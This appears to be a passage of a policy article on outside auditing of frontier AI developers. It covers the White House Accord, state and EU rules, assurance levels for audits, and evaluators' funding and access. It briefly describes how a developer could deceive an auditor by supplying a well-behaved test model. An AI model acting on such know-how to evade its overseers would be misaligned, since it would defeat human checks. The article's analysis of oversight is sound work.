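Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promise to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord lets each company choose its evaluator and decide what access the evaluator gets. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it, and it sets no consequence for a bad result.

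California went further by giving evaluators a legal status in two laws its governor signed in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposed verification organisations in 2025, with a plan for a government to license private bodies to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators would depend on the big developers for revenue and might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

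A licence establishes that an evaluator is qualified but doesn't require developers to be evaluated. NPR reported after the White House meeting that no law yet required outside evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the California laws. This may show that they want credible evaluators, but we would also expect companies to support rules that don't affect their launch dates.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028. An annual audit suits the parts of a company that change slowly, such as who approves launches and how staff report concerns, but it is badly timed for stopping a release. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra and released its successor within seven weeks, so a developer could introduce and replace several models between audits. An auditor's criticism of a launch would usually come after it had happened, and would matter mainly for later launches.

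Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill, which Fathom helped to draft, is not yet law. Licensed verification organisations are a central part of it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has told one of the sponsors that the company supports this provision, and has written that it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments. A federal rule would address one of the companies' best excuses for haste, since domestic competitors would have to wait for the same checks. But it would delay a dangerous model only if developers had to pass the assessment before release.

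The European Union is the only one of these authorities that can test a model and then directly seek its withdrawal. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them. NPR notes that the Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them. The Act also allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and to ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers are better suited to a model already on the market than to one awaiting launch, and their effect depends on whether the Commission is willing to use them against a popular product.

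Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice, which calls for giving evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues criticize the code for not specifying what "appropriate" means in practice. A developer and its evaluator could therefore disagree about access in Europe, as Apollo and OpenAI have in San Francisco, but a European regulator could eventually settle the dispute.

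| Measure | What it asks for | Effect of a bad result on release |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator, voluntarily | None set |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | A framework for verification organisations and a registry of auditors | Depends on whether another rule makes developers use them |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An annual audit from 2028 | Likely to come too late for the model in question |
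| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A federal system of verification organisations | None unless it becomes law |
| EU AI Act and code | Testing by the developer, with outside evaluators encouraged | The Commission can ask for restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### How much an audit can assure

A law that requires an audit also has to specify how thorough the audit must be, or companies could comply with a superficial one. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, offers a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. The levels describe how far a reader can trust an auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so a company could still fail a very thorough audit.

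At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public material, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and examines risks across the organisation.

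At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor assumes still less and examines more. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter. For example, an AAL-1 auditor might not be able to tell if a developer gave it a well-behaved model to test while the developer's own staff used a different one. An AAL-4 auditor would need proof that the model it tested was the one the staff used, and similar proof for training records, logs and much else. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, and they want companies and governments to pay for research that could make them feasible.

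METR's work at Anthropic has several features of AAL-2, including access to non-public systems and the right to comment on the company's practices. Apollo's access at OpenAI is deep in some areas but covers only agreed claims, so it fits AAL-2 less well. These comparisons are rough because an assurance level depends on what an evaluator verifies, and neither evaluator has yet published a report on its embedded work.

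The proposal also covers a wider range of harm than the present contracts. Auditors would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the security of models and data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the assignments announced in the autumn is a study of how chatbots affect their users, a subject OpenAI did not look into for years.

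Brundage and colleagues would also regulate the auditors. They want rules against shopping around for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Contributors to the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Fathom, whose organisations would gain work and influence if governments adopted it, though these contributors would also have to follow the stricter rules.

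### Money and staff

Outside evaluation has grown quickly from a very small base. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions received in all of 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million.

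Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, more than 1,800 times METR's new commitments. The ratio alone doesn't show that METR has too little money, since a bank examiner also has less than the bank. But evaluators have to hire from the same small group of specialists as the developers, and they need expensive computing power for large tests. Partly as a result, METR accepts free computing power from the companies it assesses.

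The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors report more honestly when the companies they check neither choose nor pay them. METR relies on donors instead of payment from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the two companies still decide whether to give it access. Donations also depend on a few funders, who may lose interest. The pooled or government funding that Anthropic favours would be steadier, but no such fund yet pays for embedded evaluators at either company.

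A shortage of staff limits what an evaluator can do, even with good access. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site and six in total. They had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgment as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

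Small organisations may also find it harder to protect what a developer shows them. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its computer systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Such incidents give developers a legitimate reason to keep evaluators on company hardware and inside company buildings, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but less reason to restrict which employees evaluators may question.
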